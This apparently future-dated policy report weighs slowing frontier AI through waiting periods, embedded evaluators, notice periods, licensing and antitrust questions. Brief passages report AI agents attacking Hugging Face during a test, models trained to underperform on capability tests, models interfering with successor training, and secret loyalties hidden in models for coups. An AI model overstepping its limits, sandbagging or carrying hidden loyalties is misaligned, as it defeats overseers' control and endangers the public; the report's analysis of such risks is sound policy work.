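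So critics can blame a slowdown only for the part of this secrecy that it adds. How much it adds depends on which use of a model the rules delay. Suppose a company starts using a new model for its own AI research as soon as training ends, and normally releases it two months later.

| Rule | Research use begins | Public release | Who has it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 0 | month 2 | company, by 2 months |
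| Six-month release delay | month 0 | month 8 | company, by 8 months |
| Nine-month waiting period | month 9 | month 2 | public, by 7 months |
| Both | month 9 | month 8 | public, by 1 month |

In this example, a release delay alone quadruples the gap, and the company can spend the extra time building a successor that outsiders know nothing about. The waiting period reverses the order, creating what the AI Futures Project calls a "negative internal-public gap". The group thinks this would help society respond, because outsiders can study a model before the company uses it to build the next one. The waiting period also postpones when a model could interfere with its successor's training.

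That advantage depends on the company choosing to release the model. The nine months run from the end of training, so a company could keep the model secret for that period and then begin using it for research. Companies need revenue, which makes this unattractive, but one that expected a decisive breakthrough might forgo it. The waiting period would also not prevent some dangerous internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing from the wait.

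A waiting period is easy to break secretly, because the company already has the model, the chips and the staff. Satellites and chip registries would show nothing unusual. Auditors would have to examine what the model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this.

### Putting evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company with much the same access as its employees. They can watch a model during training, interview staff, and check whether the company's monitoring covers all internal use of its models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team such access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic says evaluators are needed because it cannot publish safety information that would help criminals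 or competitors.

Companies still have considerable control over the arrangement. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not ask to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

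OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to speak to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is correct, that fear would make hidden problems harder to find.

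Money can compromise independence too. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing significant business ties of this kind. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

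Legislation could settle some of these questions by guaranteeing evaluators access, protecting employees who speak to them, and limiting what companies may remove from reports. It would make lawful internal work much less secret, but it would not reach an illegal laboratory, and a government could exempt its own classified programme.

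## Would announcing limits in advance cause a rush to beat them?

Companies usually learn of a new law months or years before it takes effect. If they expect a limit on AI development to hold, they have more reason to do what it will forbid while they still can. A frontier company might bring forward a training run, cut short its testing, or buy chips it does not need yet. The rush could cancel part of the intended delay, and the hurried work could be more dangerous than the work it replaced. Economists have measured this kind of rush among landowners and fossil fuel producers.

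### Cutting timber before the woodpeckers arrive

The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage the habitat of a protected species living on their land, but it does not restrict owners whose land is merely suitable for the species. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and protecting a single colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in timber. Owners could legally avoid that risk by cutting the trees before any woodpeckers arrived.

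Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, reduce the owner's choice to a simple comparison. It pays to hurry if

*p* × (*F* − *R*) > *H*,

where *p* is the chance that the restriction will apply, *F* is the value of acting freely later, *R* is the value of acting under the restriction, and *H* is the cost of hurrying. For an AI company, *F* − *R* is what it would lose if a limit stopped its project, and *H* includes the expense and the mistakes of finishing early.

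They tested this on 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina, which the US Forest Service had surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. For each plot they counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles, and they adjusted for the age, species and value of the trees. A 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1% chance of being cut between the surveys. The chance was 50.9% for a stand with 171 colonies within that distance, the average where the birds were most common. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about 2.5 to 3.3 years earlier than owners near few. The effect of colonies within 5 miles was not statistically significant, perhaps because the Act already prevented cutting on some of those plots.

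Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably changed their plans a great deal while most changed nothing. An average would not show that difference. If one owner in ten switched from cutting at 70 years to cutting at 40 and the rest changed nothing, the average would fall by three years.

In the Sandhills, the region with the most woodpeckers, they estimated that early cutting had removed habitat that could have supported 21 to 67 colonies under ideal conditions. About 84 colonies lived on private land there in the early 1980s. Even if the Act saved all 84, the rush may have offset between a quarter and four fifths of that benefit. This is a large side effect, but it does not show that the woodpeckers would have been better off without the law.

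In a later paper, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. By then, federal officials had halved the area of old pine an owner had to keep for each colony. From 1995, they also promised no further restrictions to owners who protected an agreed number of birds. Both changes reduced *F* − *R*, though the timing alone does not prove that they ended the rush.

When hurrying is easy, the response can be much larger. After North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

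### The green paradox

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called a similar problem in climate policy the "green paradox". An oil producer who expects climate policy to reduce future demand has more reason to sell oil now instead of leaving it in the ground to sell later. The extra supply lowers today's price, so people burn more oil and the climate warms faster.

*The Green Paradox* (Sinn 2015) argues that whether fossil fuel producers rush to beat a policy depends on how the policy changes over time. They speed up if the expected loss in price, discounted at the rate of return on other investments, grows over time. If the discounted loss stays constant, they do not change their plans, and if it shrinks, they have a reason to wait. A limit that starts mild and tightens therefore encourages a rush more than one that starts strict and loosens.

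Sinn thinks the paradox explains why oil in April 2015 cost about as much, after inflation, as just before the 1979 price jump. That is weak evidence, because many other things affect oil prices. Norman and Schlenker's *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (2024) provides a better test, comparing daily prices of oil futures (contracts to buy oil at a later date) with a prediction market on whether the Waxman-Markey climate bill would pass the US Congress in 2009 or 2010. Futures prices fell when passage became more likely. The effect was stronger on days when the odds moved sharply. Those moves were usually due to committee meetings scheduled long before, so falling oil prices had probably not caused them.

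They estimate that passing the bill would have raised global oil consumption at the time by 2% to 4%. The bill failed, but the debate alone added one to three days' worth of global consumption. Producers therefore seem to respond to the chance of a limit well before any law passes.

Other studies found less of a rush. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) examined a 1990 American law that limited sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants starting in 1995. Coal prices fell after the law passed, as Sinn's theory predicts. But power plants as a group did not burn significantly more coal or switch to dirtier coal, although plants that could buy coal flexibly did burn significantly more. In states where regulators had to approve each plant's compliance plan beforehand, plants seem to have bought cleaner coal early.

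A future limit can also discourage investment. *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) found that climate policies reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019. A limit can cause a rush and discourage investment at the same time, because it makes projects that pay off before it takes effect more attractive and later ones less attractive. An AI company that expected a limit in a year might hurry a training run. It might also cancel a data centre that would take two years to build, unless it could use the data centre to serve customers.

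### Buying chips before export controls

Since 2022 the United States has repeatedly tightened its controls on selling AI hardware to China. The first restriction on Nvidia's most advanced chips left no time for a rush, because the licence requirement took effect as soon as the government told the company about it in August 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that the rules still allowed, first the A800 and H800 and later the H20, and Chinese companies bought them.

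Buyers had much more warning of the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI processors need. Dawn's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, said in August Chinese companies had been buying more HBM since early that year. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Asia Business Daily, summarising a think-tank report, wrote that Huawei learned of the planned controls in August and bought mostly from Samsung until they took effect.

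China stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung shipped seven million of them in the month between the announcement and the start of the controls, according to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values those seven million at probably more than $1 billion. The full stockpile would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, at roughly eight stacks each. At that rate, the month's shipments would supply about 875,000 processors, more than the 653,000 that SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates for all of 2025.

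The figure of seven million seems to come from a single firm's estimate, and Reuters' sources had said the stockpile was hard to measure. But even if the true number was half as large, a month's notice gave Huawei enough memory for several months of production. The rush only postponed the shortage. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and China's leading memory maker to produce only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 processors the following year.

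The evidence from 2025 is firmer because it includes Nvidia's accounts. Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the three companies had asked for about a million H20 chips, ideally by the end of May. It put the request at roughly a year's supply, worth over $12 billion. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* put all Chinese orders in the first three months of the year at $16 billion or more. On 9 April the American government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export H20s. NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

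If a normal year's supply cost $12 billion, ordinary sales over the ten weeks before the rule would have been about $2.4 billion. The companies therefore received about $2.2 billion of extra chips, or two months' supply. Some of that extra was probably due to DeepSeek's success, which had sharply raised demand for computing power in China, rather than to the expected rule. Orders were much larger than deliveries, so Nvidia's limited supply held back the rush more than the buyers' caution did.

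A Chinese executive told Nikkei Asia that the whole industry had expected the rule, and the three companies had begun preparing for it the year before. An unannounced restriction can therefore still cause a rush if people expect it.

These cases show that AI companies will spend billions when they expect a rule, but not that they would develop models faster. An export control blocks new sales but lets buyers keep using the chips they already have. A limit on development would restrict how owners use their chips, so stockpiled chips would be useful only for permitted work or after the limit ended, when they would add to any compute overhang. The Chinese buyers were also outside the American government's reach, whereas a domestic regulator could inspect the companies it restricted.

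### How much delay could a rush cancel?

Suppose a government gives twelve months' notice of a three-month pause, and companies respond by making progress 25% faster until it begins. They gain 12 × 0.25 = 3 extra months of progress, which cancels the whole delay. In general, if *D* is the length of the pause, *N* the notice and *r* the increase in speed, the delay that remains is

*D* − *r* × *N*.

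The table shows how many months of progress companies would gain.

| Notice | 10% faster | 25% faster | 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 months | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 3 | 6 |

Whether the rush does net harm depends partly on when AI becomes dangerous. If a dangerous model is 20 months away at the ordinary pace, the rush and the three-month pause cancel out, and it still arrives in month 20. If it is 14 months away, companies working 25% faster finish it in just over 11 months, before the pause starts in month 12. With no announcement and no pause, it would have arrived in month 14, and with an unannounced pause starting in month 12, it would have arrived in month 17. Announcing a short pause far ahead is therefore most dangerous when the models it is meant to stop are close to completion.

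For a two-year pause, the same rush would cancel only an eighth of the delay. It would still do net harm if it caused a dangerous model to arrive before the pause began.

A 25% increase is also hard to achieve. The owner of an old pine forest can cut it at any time, but frontier companies already compete to finish first. To go faster, they would need more chips or would have to divert computing power from other uses. New chips may not be available in time. In 2024, SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, had sold all of its output of that memory for the year and nearly all of it for 2025. When the industry cannot get more chips, any extra chips one developer buys leave fewer for the others.

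Without new chips, the limit on speed is fairly tight. In the example by Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, using all of its compute would speed up research by

√(100/64) = 1.25,

exactly the 25% in the example. But the company would then have nothing left for its customers or for safety. If it took only the 4% that it had been using for safety and other research, it would speed up by about 3% and gain 11 days over a year. The safety work lost in this way could matter far more than the 11 days.

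Companies could also rush in ways this calculation leaves out. In its proposal for a pause during which companies must use all their compute to serve customers, the AI Futures Project warns that they might "frontload data generation". Developers now use existing models to write training examples and attempt problems, then train new models on the best results. A company could stockpile such data before a pause and train on it as soon as the pause ended. The proposal would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' exchanges with a model, which would stop them from making more data disguised as ordinary business but would not remove what they had already stored. A regulator could forbid training on anything generated after the announcement, but would need detailed records to tell when a company generated its data.

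### Exemptions for early finishers

Transition rules can create a rush by treating existing products more leniently than new ones. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the EU market before that date into compliance, while newer models must comply from the start. Releasing a model a few days before the cutoff could therefore give its developer two extra years to comply.

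At least two leading companies did not take the opportunity. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The exemption was probably worth little to them, because the Act mainly required documentation, a copyright policy and risk assessments, and both companies had already signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. These two releases don't rule out a rush by other companies, and they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to a rule that stopped a model altogether, because *F* − *R* would then be much larger.

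A limit has the same flaw if it depends on what each company has built by the starting date. If a pause allowed every developer to keep using whatever it had finished by 1 January, each would try to finish its strongest model in December. The 2023 open letter avoided this by proposing a fixed limit, the level of GPT-4, which companies could not raise by hurrying.

### Giving companies less reason to hurry

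Shorter notice reduces the extra progress in the table. But companies get more warning than the notice written into a law. Parliaments debate bills in public, and the oil market reacted to a bill that never passed. Frontier companies have known since at least September 2026 that a slowdown was under serious discussion. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run that November instead of rushing it, though a company that publicly favours slowing may not be typical.

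The AI Futures Project suggests starting with an immediate pause that lasts until the government has rules that would let training resume. It believes the American government could require this quickly, though some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. An immediate pause leaves companies less time to rush while officials work out the permanent rules.

Local governments use the same method when they halt construction while preparing a land-use plan. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month freeze around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. The court reasoned that without such freezes, owners would rush to build before the plan was ready.

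Acting without notice also has drawbacks. American law normally requires a public comment period for rules on domestic companies, though it exempts export controls. Comments can reveal that a rule is unworkable or would stop useful safety research. A freeze imposed before auditors are ready may also be cruder than necessary. The AI Futures Project thinks an unprepared international pause might force each country to temporarily shut down most of its GPUs.

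Another reply is that a government could apply the same restrictions to models finished during the notice period as to later ones, so that finishing early brings no legal advantage. This is harder on a company that has already spent a great deal on a lawful training run, and it may lead to lawsuits. The government could soften the rule by exempting runs that began before the announcement, as long as companies could prove when they started.

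Rules on use are also harder to beat than rules on purchases or training. Under the proposed nine-month waiting period, if a model finished training two months before the rule began, the company could not use it for AI research until seven months after the rule began. Hurrying to finish by the starting date would therefore gain the company no more than finishing early at any other time. But the company could do as much research as possible with its newest model before the rule began, and it would keep what it learned.

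A limit could instead begin when models reach a certain level of capability. Companies could not beat it by working faster, because that would bring the limit forward, but they might hide how capable their models were. The AI Futures Project expects some could train their models to do badly on the tests, but thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by searching the company's research for signs of the deception. It also warns that by the time everyone agreed AI had reached that level, AI might already have passed more dangerous milestones.

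Members of the group disagree about whether to slow AI aggressively now, but all favour testing moderate limits immediately. They suggest first requiring companies to use 5% to 20% of their compute for published safety research, while governments choose auditors and decide what access to give them. By the time any stricter limit was announced, some of the companies' compute would already be committed, and outsiders would be monitoring how they used the rest.

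## Would licensing entrench the largest AI companies?

Critics fear that rules to slow frontier AI would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Audits, reports and approvals cost money, and a large company can spread that cost over far more revenue than a small one, which might be unable to afford compliance. The burden would be heaviest under licensing, where a company needs a government's permission to train or release a model. A freeze might keep every company at its current rank. The largest companies might also shape the rules in their own favour, or use an agreement to slow down as cover for competing less.

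Higher prices and fewer choices would be real harms, but not catastrophes. A critic who says that entrenchment makes AI more dangerous also has to explain how a more concentrated industry could cause a catastrophe.

### Costs that do not shrink with company size

Suppose a licence costs every company $10 million a year in staff, testing and legal advice. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on the licence, while a company with $50 million would spend 20%. Exempting companies below a certain size removes the heaviest burdens:

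| Annual revenue | Cost if everyone pays | Cost if only companies above $500 million pay |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | none |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Illinois's 2026 law sets its threshold at $500 million, as California's law on frontier AI does. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a summary of American rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. None of these requirements is a licence, and Congress had not passed any bill requiring evaluations before release.

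A $10 million cost is also small next to the cost of frontier training. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. The licence would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run. Hardly any company could afford the run but not the licence, so compliance costs would seldom decide who reaches the frontier. They could matter much more to companies that adapt existing models, if the rules covered those companies.

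Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. A developer with rich backers could build a very capable model while earning almost nothing, especially if it gave the model away. A threshold based on compute or tested capability would cover that developer, but it might also impose the full cost of licensing on a small company. A government could avoid this by paying for the audits.

Licensing also takes time. If approval took six months, a start-up with 18 months of funding would spend a third of that time waiting, while a larger company could go on selling its existing products. Giving the regulator a deadline would limit this disadvantage but could force a decision before the testers had finished.

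### What earlier rules did to competition

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides some of the best evidence that regulation can favour large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising services, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had examined most closely.

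Smaller developers seem to have suffered for longer in the phone app market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones.

These studies give reason to worry that rules for companies that build products on AI models would entrench the largest ones. They are weaker evidence about licensing frontier developers, because the GDPR covers businesses of almost every size and anyone can write an app cheaply. But even if a licensing law exempted smaller suppliers, customers might still leave them if they think a well-known supplier is less likely to get them into legal trouble.

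Drug regulation is closer to licensing, because a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American and British drug companies to estimate the effect of stricter American approval rules. The rules greatly reduced the research productivity of smaller companies. The largest companies lost less, and they more than made up for the loss with extra sales from weaker competition. This supports the fear that licensing without exemptions would entrench the largest AI companies. But small drug companies were competitive innovators before the rules, whereas few small companies train frontier models now.

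### Would a freeze preserve the leaders' rank?

After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, several smaller developers objected that the leaders would gain most. WKAR reported that Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of companies that already had the most compute, capital and distribution. Perplexity, a San Francisco AI company, urged scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models, thought preserving his institute's six-month gap would be especially damaging while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, warned that companies locked out of a market can only sell themselves to the leader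 or close.

These companies have an interest in the outcome too, but their argument is sound for some kinds of freeze. If nobody may train a new model, a developer that is six months behind stays six months behind. If the rule instead sets a fixed ceiling at the level of today's best model, the same developer can keep training until it reaches the ceiling, which would take about six months at its present pace, or longer if it relies on learning from new frontier models. The 2023 open letter proposed such a ceiling. A cap that cut every company's research compute by the same share would leave the ratios between them unchanged.

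Under a ceiling, the leading companies would keep the advantage of their chips and customers. The ceiling would also let more developers reach the level that had worried regulators enough to set it there. Protecting competition therefore conflicts here with limiting the number of dangerous models, and a regulator would have to decide which matters more.

### Influence over the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, raised a similar concern in September, saying that companies which ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He described this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The leaders of Anthropic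 and OpenAI called for tighter rules again on 30 November (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

A company that asks for regulation may want protection from competitors, or it may believe that the danger is real and that it cannot slow down alone. The request fits both explanations, so the content of the rules is more informative. Requiring every developer to hold an expensive licence could be an effective way to keep competitors out, but a rule that exempts smaller companies and makes the largest ones admit independent auditors would be a poor one.

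OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train, and the governor vetoed it. Their opposition is evidence against the idea that safety rules are just something incumbents push for, but such rules could still help them. Large technology companies also lobbied against parts of the GDPR, yet Google gained market share when it took effect.

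For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reach the agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. The interviews don't measure how often capture occurs, and they took place before the industry's leaders called for a slowdown. Still, they suggest that the main danger may be a rule that achieves too little. In the earlier arithmetic, weak rules reduce *B*, the benefit of the slowdown, while barriers to competition add to *C* only if concentration itself is dangerous.

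### The lawsuit against four AI companies

Companies could also agree to slow down without a law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. This would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs want a court order against the agreement and three times their damages.

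The plaintiffs base their case on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' favourable replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that he knew the legal risk. Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence of intent.

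The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They accept each company's right to slow down on its own but object when competitors "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

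The plaintiffs face at least two difficulties. The first is that executives can publicly endorse an idea without agreeing to carry it out, and even Anthropic had committed only to outside evaluators, not to a slower pace. The second is that the plaintiffs must show they were harmed. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers could show more directly that improvement had slowed, but only if they could establish what the companies would have released without an agreement.

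In mid-November the case was still at an early stage and remained a proposed class action. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move the claims against it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. That ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an agreement or broken the law.

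In November, four nonprofit organisations asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. An order that bound only those five would weaken their position rather than entrench it, since every other developer could continue.

### How much can competitors agree on?

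American antitrust officials have mostly rejected exempting AI companies from antitrust law, but they remain open to the companies cooperating on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who was leading the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who had led the division earlier, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. One model is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, under which properly designed exchanges of technical information about threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

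AI companies could share descriptions of attacks, incidents and flaws in their models on similar terms. But to slow down together, they would have to agree on matters such as release dates, training investment or the pace of development, and the 2014 statement does not clearly protect such agreements. An exemption limited to safety information would therefore do little to help companies coordinate a slowdown, and one broad enough to cover a slowdown could also protect a cartel.

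Amodei publicly asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reported in October that AI companies had also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

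*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collected the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers*, doubted that a court may excuse a loss of competition because it makes people safer. In that 1978 case, engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress, not the engineers, had the authority to decide that competition was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety reasons would face the same objection.

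Existing law gives pacing agreements only limited protection. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says the statute for joint research and production ventures covers only part of what a pacing agreement would need. Guidance would commit only the agencies that issued it, so private plaintiffs could still sue. A government rule would be safer legally, since each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors. But it would also give those companies a reason to influence the rule, which is a different danger to competition.

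### From concentration to catastrophe

Concentration could be dangerous partly because it leaves fewer independent companies to check one another. Researchers at one company can expose a fault in another's model, and an employee who reports a danger can find work elsewhere. If only one or two companies remain, a regulator may also depend on them for technical advice. Independent auditors can replace some of these checks, provided the companies do not choose what the auditors see or publish.

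Another danger is a single point of failure. Suppose each company's model has a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden fault, independently of the others. If the whole economy relies on one model, there is a 5% chance that everything fails together. If five companies each supply a fifth of the economy, the chance that all five models are faulty is about one in three million. But the chance that at least one is faulty rises to

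1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

A fault in the AI that hospitals and power companies use is most dangerous when it affects all of them at once, so having five suppliers is much safer than having one. But if one uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, a single fault is enough, and five developers create more danger than one. Five suppliers also offer less protection than the hospital example suggests, because developers use similar methods and sometimes train on one another's outputs, so their faults are not independent. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, extra teams can increase the chance of a disaster, which is another reason to want fewer developers.

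Concentration could also help somebody seize political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, explains that people who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems able to do those jobs would weaken that protection. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him or her. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in models that an army later used. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

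Licensing would make sole access to the strongest models more likely if it left only one or two frontier companies. It would also make a secret loyalty in an AI system more damaging if every part of the armed forces bought from the same company. It would matter less where a head of state demands loyal systems, because he or she could order them in a competitive market too. A licence could reduce these dangers by requiring audits for hidden loyalties and records of how a company uses its strongest models internally. Enforcing it would also give the state more power, which is a separate danger.

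Nobody has observed such a coup, so these mechanisms are hypothetical. But they do show that market share alone is a poor measure of the danger. Two companies under independent supervision could be safer than five that let nobody see what their models are doing.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against restricting who may build powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. They think drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control would probably make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer resilience, which means reducing the harm from failures and attacks wherever they occur.

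*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says policies that keep AI in few hands are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. Suppose licensing kept a dangerous hacking model away from criminals for two years, but software companies did nothing to repair their products in that time. If criminals then stole a copy, everyone would be unprepared. Better software and faster repairs would protect people no matter which developer made the model.

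This is a good argument for investing in defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments that fail to do so may have to adopt more onerous and less effective measures. It is less persuasive as an argument against every slowdown, because governments can slow AI and invest in defences at the same time, and a delay gives defenders more time. The claim that drastic measures would make things much worse also depends on AI being controllable. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against that assumption, though the victim noticed and investigated it, as a resilient organisation should. Resilience would be much less reliable against systems that could defeat many defences at once.

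### Would an unrestricted race concentrate power more?

Defenders of slowing reply that high training costs have already concentrated the frontier. That limits how much further licensing could concentrate it, but newcomers with enough money can still enter. Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023, and three years later the subscribers' lawsuit named it among the four leading developers. Licensing that kept out such newcomers would make the industry less competitive.

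A race in automated research could reduce competition more. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and AI makes research ten times faster once a company has fully automated it, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes for AI that outperforms top experts. By the time the second company automates its research, the first has made

3 × 10 = 30 months

of progress at the old pace. If a rule held the speedup to twofold, the leader would have made only six months of progress. The second company would still be three months behind in time, but much closer in capability, and a small group at the first company would be less able to overpower everyone else.

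The size of this effect is uncertain. A shortage of chips for experiments might prevent a tenfold speedup, and the second company might copy or steal some of the leader's methods. A slowdown would not narrow the gap if it bound only the follower, or if the leader could secretly break the rules. But a limit on every company's automated research restrains the leader when a small head start could become a very large one. A waiting period would have a similar effect.

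## Could a temporary slowdown become permanent, and at what cost?

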